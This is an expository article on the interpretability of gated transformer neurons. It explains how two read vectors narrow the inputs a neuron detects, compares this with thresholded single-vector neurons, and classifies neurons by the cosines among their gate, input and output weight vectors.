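# Multiple read directions and the detection of narrow features in transformer neurons

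## What a transformer neuron reads and writes

Transformers are the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. Each neuron in a transformer computes a single number from the model's internal state, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the state. To compute the number, the neuron compares the state with one weight vector in older models, or with two in most recent models, where it multiplies the results. The comparison determines which inputs the neuron responds to. This matters to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network compute, because a neuron that responds to a small and coherent set of inputs is far easier to describe than one that responds to half of all inputs.

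### The residual stream and its features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers at each token's position. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector at each position the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers only add to it, so each layer's contribution stays available to later layers unless one of them adds its opposite. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an output embedding, a matrix with one vector per token in the vocabulary, to score every candidate for the next token.

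Before each MLP the model normalises the stream. Llama and the many models built like it use RMSNorm, which divides the stream h by its length and multiplies by the square root of its number of dimensions d:

x = √d · h / ‖h‖

In practice the formula also has a learned scale for each coordinate, but *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) leaves it out because the weights that follow can absorb it. Without it, every normalised vector x has length √d, so inputs to the MLP differ only in direction.

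The individual coordinates of the stream have no special meaning. One could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. On the usual assumption, each feature (a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French") has a direction f of its own, and the stream is approximately a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are active:

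h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

This is a hypothesis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) support it by noting that the word embeddings for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" land near "queen", and that most of a network's computation is linear. They are less sure what a feature is. Of three candidate definitions, they mostly use "a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron", but they warn against settling on it too early.

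### A neuron with one read vector

An ordinary neuron has a read vector w_in and an output vector w_out. It takes the dot product of w_in with the normalised stream (the reading), passes the reading through a nonlinear function, and adds the corresponding multiple of w_out to the stream:

contribution = ReLU(w_in · x) · w_out

ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), the original transformer used ReLU, while BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, a smooth function with nearly the same shape. GELU(t) is t times the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t.

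Early transformers also added a constant, the bias, to each reading. Many later ones drop it, so their ReLU neurons are active when w_in · x > 0. The boundary, w_in · x = 0, is a flat surface through the origin that divides the space in half. Half of all directions therefore activate the neuron, and if x activates it, −x does not. Making w_in longer increases the response but doesn't change which inputs activate the neuron.

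A negative bias would shrink the region where the neuron is active. With a bias of −b, the neuron is active only when w_in · x > b. Because all inputs have the same length, this region is a cap around the direction of w_in. A neuron with a single read vector can therefore achieve narrow detection, meaning a strong positive response to only a small part of the possible inputs, but it needs a threshold to do so. Models without biases must achieve narrow detection another way.

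### A neuron with two

A gated neuron has three weight vectors. Two of them read: the gate vector w_gate and the linear input vector w_in. The output vector w_out is the direction in which the neuron writes. The activation is

a(x) = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

and the neuron adds a(x) · w_out to the residual stream. The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons. Swish, which also goes by the name SiLU, is t divided by (1 + e^−t), another smooth relative of ReLU. Code libraries often call the matrices that hold the three kinds of vector "gate", "up" and "down", as Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out; GLUScope is their tool for browsing the activations of such neurons.

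If the gate reading is 2 and the linear reading is 3, the activation is Swish(2) × 3, or about 1.76 × 3 ≈ 5.3. If the linear reading is −3 instead, the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it, which an ordinary ReLU neuron cannot do. The gate is open when the gate reading is positive and closed otherwise. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) gives the lowest values of the two common gate functions as −0.278 for Swish and −0.170 for GELU, so a neuron with a closed gate still passes on a small multiple of its linear reading with the sign reversed.

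Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced this design to transformers, adapting the gated linear units that Dauphin and colleagues had used in convolutional language models. The design is called SwiGLU when it uses Swish and GeGLU when it uses GELU. Because a gated layer has three weight matrices instead of the usual two, Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in his experiments, to compare layers with the same number of parameters. Later models have kept roughly that proportion. OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is about 2.7 neurons per dimension, compared with the older rule of thumb of four.

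Gated neurons are now standard. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) study twelve gated models from six families. Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi use SwiGLU, and Gemma uses GeGLU. Qwen3 still uses SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted gated variant in modern language models. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey of open models last updated in April 2026, lists the move from GELU to SwiGLU among the modest refinements made since GPT-2. Mixture-of-experts models have gated neurons too. Each layer of OLMoE-1B-7B, for example, has 64 small SwiGLU networks, eight of which process each token. The ungated models that researchers still study, such as GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, are mostly older, and much of what the field knows about single neurons comes from them.

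Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's output unchanged, because the first reversal flips the sign of the activation and the second cancels that flip. This affects any comparison involving these vectors. For example, whether w_in points towards a concept or away from it is meaningful only if the direction of w_out is also known. Reversing the sign of the gate vector can't be cancelled in this way, because Swish(−t) is not −Swish(t).

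### Comparing vectors with each other and with tokens

The standard measure of how far two vectors agree is their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for orthogonal vectors and −1 for opposite ones. A gated neuron has three such cosines, one for each pair of its vectors. The symmetry flips w_in and w_out together, so it preserves the sign of cos(w_in, w_out) but reverses the signs of the other two. Gerstner and Schütze therefore report only the absolute values of cos(w_gate, w_in) and cos(w_gate, w_out) when they plot how the cosines vary across layers.

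Whether a cosine counts as large depends on the number of dimensions. If we rotate the space so that one of two random directions in d dimensions lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the other unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d. In Llama-3.2-3B, where d = 3,072, the standard deviation is 0.018, and a cosine of 0.1 is more than five standard deviations above the mean. Trained weights are not random draws, however, and even a cosine far above this baseline can leave most of each vector's squared length outside the direction of the other. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of it lies along the other vector.

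A neuron with one read vector and no bias responds to half of all directions, but most of these responses are weak. The reading w · x equals √d · ‖w‖ · cos(w, x). Its magnitude is typically about ‖w‖ for a random input and √d times that for a perfectly aligned one, or about 55 times as much in Llama-3.2-3B. The weak responses still add up, because the neuron responds at least weakly to half of the inputs unrelated to its concept.

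Researchers often interpret a weight vector by vocabulary projection. They multiply the vector by the model's output embedding to get a score for each token, then look at the highest-scoring tokens. Gerstner and Schütze do this for neuron 4737 in layer 28 of OLMo-7B. The top tokens for its output vector are forms of "review". Its two read vectors point in a similar direction, with cosines to the output vector of 0.50 (gate) and 0.71 (linear input), compared with a chance level of 0.016 in this model. From the weights alone, one would predict that the neuron detects the expectation of "review" and strengthens it. The neuron's strongest activation in a sample of 20 million tokens supports this prediction. It occurred at the line break after an e-book's description, just before the word "Reviews".

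Vocabulary projection works best close to the output, where the stream already resembles a prediction of the next token. For neurons in early layers, Gerstner and Schütze sometimes use the input embedding instead. This is how they found a neuron in the first layer whose gate vector, −w_in and −w_out are all close to "box". The neuron activates on "Xbox". Flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change a neuron's output, so this neuron is equivalent to one whose three vectors all point towards "box". Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that such examples could be criticized as cherry-picked, since they chose neurons they expected to be interpretable.

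### Superposition, interference and polysemantic neurons

Many neurons have no label as tidy as "review". The most common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of *nearly* orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d, and a model can use these to represent the additional features.

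Elhage and colleagues showed that trained networks can do this. They trained very small models to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions, for instance 20 features into five, and then reconstruct the list. When all the features were active most of the time, the model gave the most important ones orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, at first in pairs that pointed opposite ways. A purely linear model never did this, because it lacked the ReLU at the output that, with the help of a negative bias, could cut small unwanted values to zero. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how far these results carry over to large language models.

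The unwanted values are interference. Suppose that a neuron's read vector is exactly f₁, the unit-length direction of the feature it should detect. Before normalisation rescales everything, its reading is

f₁ · h = a₁ + a₂(f₁ · f₂) + a₃(f₁ · f₃) + …

The first term is the signal, and the rest is interference from other active features on the read vector for f₁. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, in random directions of a 3,072-dimensional stream, their contributions have a combined standard deviation of 10 × 0.018, or 0.18, against a signal of 1. That much noise is tolerable, but it grows with the number and strength of the active features, and features with related meanings may well overlap more than random ones. Interference also has a counterpart in the weights, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, see as a central obstacle to explaining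 a model's circuits in general rather than on one example at a time.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. One possible cause of this observation is superposition, the claim that a model stores more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. Some neurons would then have to respond to more than one feature. However, a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition.

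This can happen when the features are few and mutually orthogonal but do not line up with the neurons. Suppose a network must output the product of two independent quantities p and q. Ordinary neurons can approximate it through the identity pq = ((p + q)² − (p − q)²)/4, with some neurons reading p + q and others p − q. Varying one quantity at a time will then reveal neurons that respond to both, even though the network has two dimensions for its two features. Rotating the axes would separate p from q, whereas no rotation can separate features in superposition. Two gated neurons can compute pq exactly, because Swish(t) − Swish(−t) = t. Both read q through w_in, their gates read p and −p, and their output vectors are opposite.

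A model may also represent some properties nonlinearly, so that the strength of an activation changes its meaning and no single direction corresponds to the concept. Parts of a network could conceivably store memorised data in a dense code, like a computer file, with essentially no features. Some neurons may look polysemantic only because the observer doesn't know the concept they track. For example, a neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would respond both to heating and to the mixing of two gases, and an observer who had never heard of entropy would list these as unrelated triggers.

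These cases call for different remedies, and a second read vector does not obviously help with all of them. It bears most directly on interference, where a single reading cannot distinguish a feature that is present from several others that add up to the same value. If w_gate and w_in are parallel, both readings are multiples of the same number, and the neuron still sorts its inputs along one direction. If they are not parallel, the neuron has two different measurements of the same input and can respond positively to a region smaller than a half-space. Gerstner and Schütze found that the two read vectors are close to orthogonal in most Llama-3.2-3B neurons. Shazeer found that gated layers, whose neurons have this second read vector, predicted missing text better than ordinary layers of the same size, but credited "divine benevolence" rather than offering an explanation.

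## How two read vectors narrow the region a neuron detects

Two orthogonal read vectors can both test for the same feature. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this in two dimensions, with w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, 1) and a feature in the direction (1, 1). Each read vector has a cosine of √2/2, or about 0.71, with the feature, so an input in that direction makes both readings positive. If both read vectors were (1, 0), the neuron would activate positively on the half-plane to the right of the vertical axis. With the orthogonal pair, both readings are positive only in the upper right quadrant, which is half as large.

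Gerstner and Schütze conclude that a second read vector lets a neuron detect a concept more precisely, and they suggest that this is why so many gated neurons have nearly orthogonal read vectors. Their argument is purely geometric. Whether a smaller region improves detection depends on which inputs the neuron has to reject and how well a single read vector could have detected the concept.

### The share of inputs that pass both tests

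Suppose that inputs are isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely, and let θ be the angle between the two read vectors. Only the part of the input that lies in the plane of the read vectors affects the readings, and the direction of that part is equally likely to fall anywhere on a circle. Each reading is positive on the half of the circle centred on its read vector. The two half-circles are offset by θ, so they overlap in an arc of π − θ radians out of 2π:

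share of inputs with both readings positive = (π − θ) / 2π

The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so the quadrant argument holds in a 3,072-dimensional residual stream as well as in a two-dimensional drawing.

The formula is older than gated transformers and appears in research on kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two inputs are. The arc-cosine kernel of order zero measures similarity by how often a neuron with random weights is active on both inputs, so the two fixed vectors are inputs and the random vector is a weight vector. *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) derives the same arc of π − θ, along with a version for neurons with thresholds. *Quadrature-based features for kernel approximation* (2018) gives the kernel as 1 − θ/π, which is twice the share above.

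| Angle between the read vectors | Inputs with both readings positive | Cosine of each read vector with the direction halfway between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60° | 33% | 0.87 |
| 90° | 25% | 0.71 |
| 120° | 17% | 0.50 |
| 180° | 0% | 0.00 |

As the read vectors move apart, the region shrinks, but each vector also picks up less of the feature that lies between them, as the last column shows. The same trade-off would apply to a neuron with more than two read vectors. With k orthogonal read vectors, a fraction 2^−k of inputs make every reading positive, and the cosine of each vector with the target falls to 1/√k. With ten, about one input in a thousand would make every reading positive, but each cosine would be only 0.32.

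For a real gated neuron, "both readings positive" is not quite the same as "activation positive". Swish multiplies its input by the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), which rises from 0 to 1, so the activation is the plain product of the two readings, scaled down by a factor that depends on the gate:

a(x) = σ(w_gate · x) × (w_gate · x)(w_in · x)

Since the sigmoid is always positive, the activation has the same sign as the product of the two readings, which is also positive when both are negative. A neuron with orthogonal read vectors therefore still responds positively to half of all inputs. When both readings are negative, however, the gate is closed and the activation is at most 0.278 times the size of the linear reading, so the second read vector narrows the region of *strong* positive responses. Only a ReLU gate, which outputs exactly zero when closed, would limit all positive responses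 to the quadrant where both readings are positive.

Orthogonal read vectors also change the neuron's average response to inputs unrelated to its concept. With read vectors of length 1, the average activation over isotropic inputs is (cos θ)/2. If the read vectors are parallel, the average is 0.5, so the neuron's weak responses to unrelated inputs add up to a steady push along w_out. If they are orthogonal, the linear reading is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the gate reading is, so the individual responses remain but tend to cancel, and the average is zero.

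### One direction for, one direction against

Call the two read vectors a and b, and suppose that they are orthogonal and have length 1. Let u be the unit vector halfway between them and v the unit vector perpendicular to u in the same plane, so that

a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2

Multiplying the two readings out gives

(a · x)(b · x) = ((u · x)² − (v · x)²) / 2

The product is positive if the input contains more of u than of v, and negative if it contains more of v. In the two-dimensional example, u is the (1, 1) direction that the neuron is supposed to detect, and v is the (1, −1) direction, along which the two read vectors differ.

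For read vectors at any other angle, the two squares have unequal weights:

(a · x)(b · x) = ½(1 + cos θ)(u · x)² − ½(1 − cos θ)(v · x)²

When the read vectors are 60° apart, the weights are 0.75 and −0.25, so the product is negative only if the input's component along v is more than √3 times its component along u in magnitude. At 0° the second weight is zero, so the component along v no longer reduces the product. If the read vectors have lengths other than 1, the product is multiplied by both lengths, and u and v are the directions of the sum and difference of the two vectors after each is scaled to length 1.

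These weights, (cos θ ± 1)/2, are the eigenvalues of a matrix. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) study bilinear layers, which are gated layers without the Swish. They write the product of two readings as xᵀBx, where each entry of the matrix B is the coefficient on a product of two input coordinates. Exchanging the two read vectors turns B into its transpose and leaves the product unchanged, so only the symmetric part of B, (B + Bᵀ)/2, affects the output. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, each of which contributes its squared reading times its eigenvalue. For one neuron, at most two eigenvectors, u and v, have nonzero eigenvalues. Pearce and colleagues mostly apply the method to whole layers, where eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues can reduce the output, as v does here. For example, in a classifier of handwritten digits, they expect an eigenvector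 that responds to horizontal lines to cancel the "1" output's mistaken response to images of a 4.

Because the formula contains squares, it gives the same value for x and −x, so a bilinear neuron responds equally to a feature and its opposite. The sigmoid factor in a SwiGLU neuron removes most of this ambiguity. An input of 4u, the target at strength 4, gives two readings of 2.83, whose product is 8. The gate is almost fully open, so the activation is about 7.55. An input of −4u gives the same product, but the activation is only 0.45.

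The two activations add up to exactly 8 because Swish(t) − Swish(−t) = t, the same identity that allows two gated neurons to compute a product. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) uses this relation between the responses to x and −x to reconstruct the weights of a gated MLP from its outputs alone. The identity also means that the difference of squares exactly equals the sum of a gated neuron's responses to two opposite inputs, and the gate only determines how that sum is divided between them.

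The weights don't determine which of u and v is the target and which is the distraction. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the output unchanged, and if b is w_in, it also turns b into −b, which exchanges u and v. So "detects u and adds w_out" and "detects v and subtracts w_out" describe the same neuron, and an interpretation that names a single detected concept covers only half of what the neuron does.

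### What happens to a similar but wrong input

A distractor is a different feature that resembles the target. For example, a distractor with direction d = 0.5u + 0.87v has a cosine of 0.5 with u. At strength 4, it produces the input 2u + 3.46v.

When both read vectors of a gated neuron lie along u, this distractor produces a reading of 2 on each and an activation of 3.5. The target at strength 4 produces an activation of 15.7. The neuron responds to both in the same direction, but less strongly to the distractor.

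With the orthogonal read vectors a and b, the distractor's readings are 3.86 and −1.04, and their product is −4. The product is negative because the distractor contains more of v than of u. The activation is −3.92 if a is the gate, since the gate is then wide open, and −1.05 if b is the gate, since the gate is then closed.

| Input | a · x | b · x | Activation with a as gate | Activation with b as gate |
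|---|---|---|---|---|
| target, 4u | 2.83 | 2.83 | 7.55 | 7.55 |
| distractor, 2u + 3.46v | 3.86 | −1.04 | −3.92 | −1.05 |
| mirror image, 2u − 3.46v | −1.04 | 3.86 | −1.05 | −3.92 |
| opposing direction, 4v | 2.83 | −2.83 | −7.55 | −0.45 |
| reversed target, −4u | −2.83 | −2.83 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The neuron still writes an output when it rejects the distractor. With a as the gate, it subtracts about half as much of its output vector as it would have added for the target. If the output vector stands for "review", a context that merely resembles the start of a review makes that word less likely. This may well be useful, since a close look-alike is evidence against the target, but a detector that stays at zero unless its feature is present does something different. Gerstner and Schütze built GLUScope to record the strongest activations separately for each combination of signs because different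 combinations can have quite different functions.

Swapping a and b changes the neuron's output, although it doesn't affect the identity in the last subsection. The neuron responds strongly, with positive or negative output, to inputs on the side of the space the gate vector points towards, and weakly to inputs on the other side. To minimise the response to a particular distractor, the gate should be the read vector on which that distractor scores negatively. A neuron whose gate is b responds weakly to d, but it responds to the mirror image of d with −3.92, so no single arrangement of the two vectors minimises both responses.

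Changing the length of w_in only scales the activation, but changing the length of the gate vector also affects how strongly the neuron responds to the distractor relative to the target. If b is the gate and becomes three times as long, the activation for the target rises to 24.0 and that for the distractor shrinks to −0.51, which is 2% of the target's size instead of 14%. This happens because a longer gate vector makes the gate behave more like a ReLU.

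The second read vector helps only against distractors that differ from the target along v. Suppose the distractor is instead 0.5u + 0.87w, where w is perpendicular to both read vectors. At strength 4, both readings are 1.41 and the activation is 1.6, which is 21% of the response to the target. The figure was 22% for the neuron with two parallel read vectors, so making them orthogonal barely helps here. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of a randomly chosen distractor's length outside u would lie in directions like w. Orthogonal read vectors therefore improve discrimination only if training has placed v along a direction in which common distractors differ from the target.

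### Compared with one read vector and a threshold

Raising the threshold at which a neuron responds shrinks the region it detects, however many read vectors it has. Testing whether two read vectors detect more precisely therefore requires comparing designs that respond equally often to unrelated inputs and counting how many targets each detects.

Suppose the unrelated inputs are Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the target adds 2u to the noise. Two orthogonal read vectors let through 25% of the noise if both readings must be positive. A single read vector along u lets through the same share if its reading must exceed 0.674.

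When the target is present, the single reading averages 2 and exceeds the threshold 91% of the time. With two read vectors, each reading averages only 2/√2 = 1.41 and is positive 92% of the time, so both are positive in 0.92², or 85%, of cases. The single read vector with a threshold is therefore the better detector, and its advantage grows as the alternative uses more read vectors. Four orthogonal read vectors let through 6.25% of the noise and detect 50% of the targets, while one read vector at the same false-alarm rate detects 68%.

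The reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. For a given rate of false alarms, the most sensitive test compares how probable the input is with the target present and without it, and accepts the input if the ratio is high enough. With this noise and this target, the ratio is exp(2u · x − 2), which depends only on the reading along u, so a threshold on that reading is the best possible test. The test with two read vectors also depends on v · x. As a result, it rejects an input with u · x = 2 and v · x = 2.5, which probably contains the target, and accepts one with u · x = 0.1 and v · x = 0, which probably doesn't. Using the size of the activation instead of the signs of the readings can't outperform the threshold on u · x either, because no function of x can.

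Two read vectors therefore give more precise detection than a single read vector without a threshold. The single vector responds to 98% of the targets but also to 50% of the noise, with no way to lower that 50%. For isotropic noise, however, two read vectors are no more precise than a single read vector with a bias.

The same holds when the inputs to be rejected have more structure. The earlier distractor 2u + 3.46v and its mirror image, 2u − 3.46v, have exactly the same reading along u as the target 2u, so the thresholded neuron accepts each of them 91% of the time with the same noise added. The neuron with two read vectors accepts each of them only 15% of the time, because one of its readings averages −1.04, and it still accepts 85% of the targets.

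A single read vector could reject one of these distractors, but not both. Reading along b instead of u, for example, gives a negative value for the first. The target 2u is the exact average of the two distractors, so any linear reading of the target is the average of their readings, and at least one distractor scores as high as the target or higher. No choice of direction and threshold can therefore accept the target and reject both distractors. This is the strongest reason to expect a benefit from a second read vector, since it applies whether or not the neuron has a bias. An ordinary layer could also do the gated neuron's task by using three neurons, one that reads u and two that read v and −v and write in the opposite direction.

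### A constant part of the stream in place of a bias

The other reason to expect a benefit is that many gated layers, including the Qwen, Llama and Gemma blocks that Shi and Fu tested, have no biases to set a threshold.

A neuron can have a threshold without a bias parameter. Suppose every input has the same reading, say 7, along a direction m of length 1. A neuron that reads u − (0.674/7)m then gets u · x − 0.674, which is exactly the thresholded reading from the previous comparison. Pearce and colleagues use the same equivalence to fold biases into the weight matrix, by adding an input coordinate that always equals 1. It is an open question whether trained language models contain anything constant enough to serve as that coordinate.

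Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, finds that neurons' activation thresholds come from their read vectors' response to a direction carried in the stream. This direction is the average of the normalised MLP input over a large body of text. In Phi-2, an ungated model with 2.7 billion parameters and explicit biases, Tuomi split each neuron's reading of this average input into contributions from the read vector and the bias. At the middle layers, the read vector's contribution was around 50 times as large as the bias's. The typical neuron's reading of the average input was negative, so an input had to overcome this before the neuron became active. When Tuomi removed the average direction from the stream at layer 10, about nine times as many activations exceeded 0.5. Removing the same amount along a random direction had almost no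 effect.

Qwen2.5-1.5B is the more relevant test because it uses SwiGLU and has no gate bias. At one layer, the gates' thresholds come from the residual stream itself. Removing the stream's average direction there increased the share of positions at which a gate was open by 30 percentage points, and doubling it reduced the share by 8. Removing an equal amount along a random direction changed the share by about 0.01 points.

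Such a threshold is fairly steady. In Phi-2, the stream's component along the average direction varies by only about 12% from one position to another. The same variation in a threshold of 0.674 would give a standard deviation of 0.08, which is negligible next to noise of 1. The threshold does depend on the kind of text. The average direction for code has a cosine of 0.76 to 0.84 with the one for prose, so a neuron that relied on the prose direction would have a threshold about a fifth lower on code, if the average input vectors are equally long. When Tuomi gave the model a single repeated token, the component at layer 8 fell from 6.8 to 0.9, and the share of positions at which neurons in layer 24 were active rose from 9% to 79%. Four different tokens were enough to restore the component, so ordinary text does not cause this drop. The mechanism does not work in the OPT models, because a bias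 in the normalisation step cancels the constant component.

The constant component is not just a replacement for missing biases, since Phi-2 has biases and hardly uses them for this purpose. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports something similar for a very different architecture, whose internal state has a nearly constant average. Adding an explicit bias to the part of that model that produces its output reduced the length of the average by only 6%. The constant component may have other functions, but it leaves less room for features, because normalisation fixes the total length of the stream. In Phi-2 the average takes up between 33% and 44% of the stream's length before normalisation, or roughly 11% to 19% of its squared length.

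Measurements of how often gates are open agree with Tuomi's findings. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a given token in ten gated models, compared with the half expected for isotropic inputs and no thresholds. If the linear reading is still equally likely to be positive or negative, and is independent of the gate, both readings are positive for 8% to 19% of inputs instead of 25%. A threshold on the gate makes the region smaller, but a single read vector with a threshold still does better. If the gate is closed for 75% of the noise and the linear reading has no threshold, two orthogonal read vectors let through 12.5% of the noise and catch 71% of targets at strength 2. One read vector with a threshold catches 80% at the same rate of false alarms.

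A constant component also shifts the readings away from zero, so the formula for the share of inputs can be far off for an individual neuron. For example, neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B has read vectors with a cosine of 0.72, if one chooses the signs so that its output vector points towards "again". If inputs were isotropic, its gate would be open and its linear reading negative at 12% of tokens, but Gerstner and Schütze found this combination at 67.7%. A constant component that raises the gate reading and lowers the linear one would produce such an imbalance, but so would other asymmetries in the text.

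Distractors on both sides of the target explain orthogonal read vectors better than the lack of a bias parameter does. Bias-free models can still set thresholds, but no threshold can exclude distractors on both sides without also excluding the target. If this explanation is right, the sum of a neuron's normalised read vectors should point towards its concept, and their difference should point towards whatever separates that concept from its most common look-alikes.

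## Classes of gated neurons by what they read and write

What a neuron does with a feature it detects depends on its output vector. A neuron that detects "review" may add more of the "review" direction to the residual stream, remove some of it, or write something else. Gerstner and Schütze note that few studies of single neurons compare the inputs that activate a neuron with the effect of its output. Their 2025 classification makes this comparison using only the weights. It sorts neurons into six classes by the cosines among the gate vector, the linear input vector and the output vector. The computation took less than a minute for each model.

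### Three cosines and six classes

Each class has a prototype in which the output vector is exactly parallel or orthogonal to each of the read vectors. Trained weights never match these prototypes exactly, so Gerstner and Schütze treat two vectors as parallel if their cosine is above 0.5, opposite if it is below −0.5, and orthogonal if it is in between.

| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Expected size of cos(w_gate, w_in) |
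|---|---|---|---|
| enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | below 0.5 |
| orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | any |

A gated neuron's class depends on cos(w_gate, w_out) and cos(w_in, w_out). Only the absolute value of cos(w_gate, w_out) matters, because reversing both w_in and w_out flips its sign without changing the neuron's output. The same reversal preserves the sign of cos(w_in, w_out), so that sign can separate enrichment from depletion.

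### One example in all six classes

Suppose "review" and "a verb is expected" are features with orthogonal unit directions. In four of the six classes, the linear input vector can be the "review" direction and the gate vector the "verb expected" direction. These four classes differ only in their output vectors. In the prototypes of enrichment and depletion, the linear input and gate vectors lie along the same line, so both read "review". The gate's reading in the table is 2 where it reads "verb expected".

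| Class | Gate reads | Output vector | Added when "review" reads 3 | Added when "review" reads −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enrichment | review | review | 8.6 × review | 0.4 × review |
| conditional enrichment | verb expected | review | 5.3 × review | −5.3 × review |
| depletion | review | −review | −8.6 × review | −0.4 × review |
| conditional depletion | verb expected | −review | −5.3 × review | 5.3 × review |
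| proportional change | verb expected | verb expected | 5.3 × verb expected | −5.3 × verb expected |
| orthogonal output | verb expected | publish | 5.3 × publish | −5.3 × publish |

The conditional enrichment neuron amplifies whatever it finds along the "review" direction. If the stream points towards "review", the neuron pushes it further that way, and if the stream points away from "review", the neuron pushes it further away. To see that this is a pure rescaling, write f for the "review" direction, g for the gate reading and h for the stream before normalisation. The linear reading is then (√d / ‖h‖)(f · h), and after the neuron has added its output, the stream's component along f is

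(1 + (√d / ‖h‖) · Swish(g)) × (f · h)

The multiplier depends on the gate reading, not on the sign of f · h. If the second term in the bracket is 0.3, a positive and a negative component both grow by 30%. This could be useful if the model stores two mutually exclusive features in opposite directions, as the toy models of superposition did, because the neuron would strengthen whichever one was present. If "review" only occurs with a positive sign, negative readings are noise, and the neuron amplifies that noise too. When the gate is closed, Swish(g) is slightly negative, so the neuron shrinks the component a little.

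An enrichment neuron responds strongly to only one sign of a feature. When the reading for "review" is −3, the gate is nearly shut and the neuron barely activates. Its activation also grows faster than the readings. Doubling the amount of "review" doubles both readings and raises the activation from 8.6 to 35.9, whereas the conditional neuron's activation only doubles if the gate reading stays the same. Enrichment therefore amplifies strong features more than weak ones.

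The depletion neuron removes "review" where it is strongly present and has little effect elsewhere. The conditional depletion neuron's multiplier has a minus sign in place of the plus sign. When the subtracted term is 0.3, this neuron shrinks the "review" component by 30%, whichever way the component points. At 1 it erases the component, and above 1 it reverses the component's direction.

In the proportional change neuron, the gate reads the same feature that the output writes, and the linear input determines the direction and size of the change. For example, when "verb expected" is already present, the neuron strengthens it if the "review" reading is positive and weakens it if the reading is negative, in proportion to the reading. A neuron that wrote "minus verb expected" would do the same with the signs of "review" exchanged, so it belongs to the same class.

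The orthogonal output neuron writes a feature that it does not read. In the example, it promotes "publish" when a verb is expected and "review" is present. The two read vectors in this class can have any relation to each other. If they are parallel, the neuron detects one feature and writes another, as an ordinary neuron can.

### What orthogonal read vectors allow

The three cosines constrain one another. If the read vectors are orthogonal, one can split the output vector, scaled to length 1, into a part along the gate vector, a part along the linear input vector and a remainder perpendicular to both. The lengths of the first two parts are the sizes of the two read–write cosines, and by Pythagoras the three squared lengths add up to 1. Therefore

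cos²(w_gate, w_out) + cos²(w_in, w_out) ≤ 1

Gerstner and Schütze plot each neuron as a point with these two cosines as its coordinates. Neurons with orthogonal read vectors must lie within a circle of radius 1, so an output vector nearly parallel to w_in can overlap only slightly with the gate. For example, if its cosine with w_in is 0.95, its cosine with the gate can be at most 0.31.

For read vectors at any angle, the condition on the three cosines p = cos(w_gate, w_out), q = cos(w_in, w_out) and r = cos(w_gate, w_in) is

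1 + 2pqr − p² − q² − r² ≥ 0

At r = 0 this is the circle. At r = 1 the left side becomes −(p − q)², so p and q must be equal, as expected when the two read vectors point the same way. For r between 0 and 1, the allowed points fill an ellipse that narrows as the read vectors become more closely aligned.

The condition also shows that p and q constrain r only loosely. If both are 0.5, r can be anything from −0.5 to 1, so two read vectors that both resemble the output vector need not resemble each other. If p and q are equal, r is guaranteed to exceed 0.5 only when both exceed 0.87. Gerstner and Schütze therefore label a neuron "atypical" if its cos(w_gate, w_in) falls on the wrong side of the cutoff for its class. Orthogonal output has no atypical variant because its prototype allows any angle between the read vectors.

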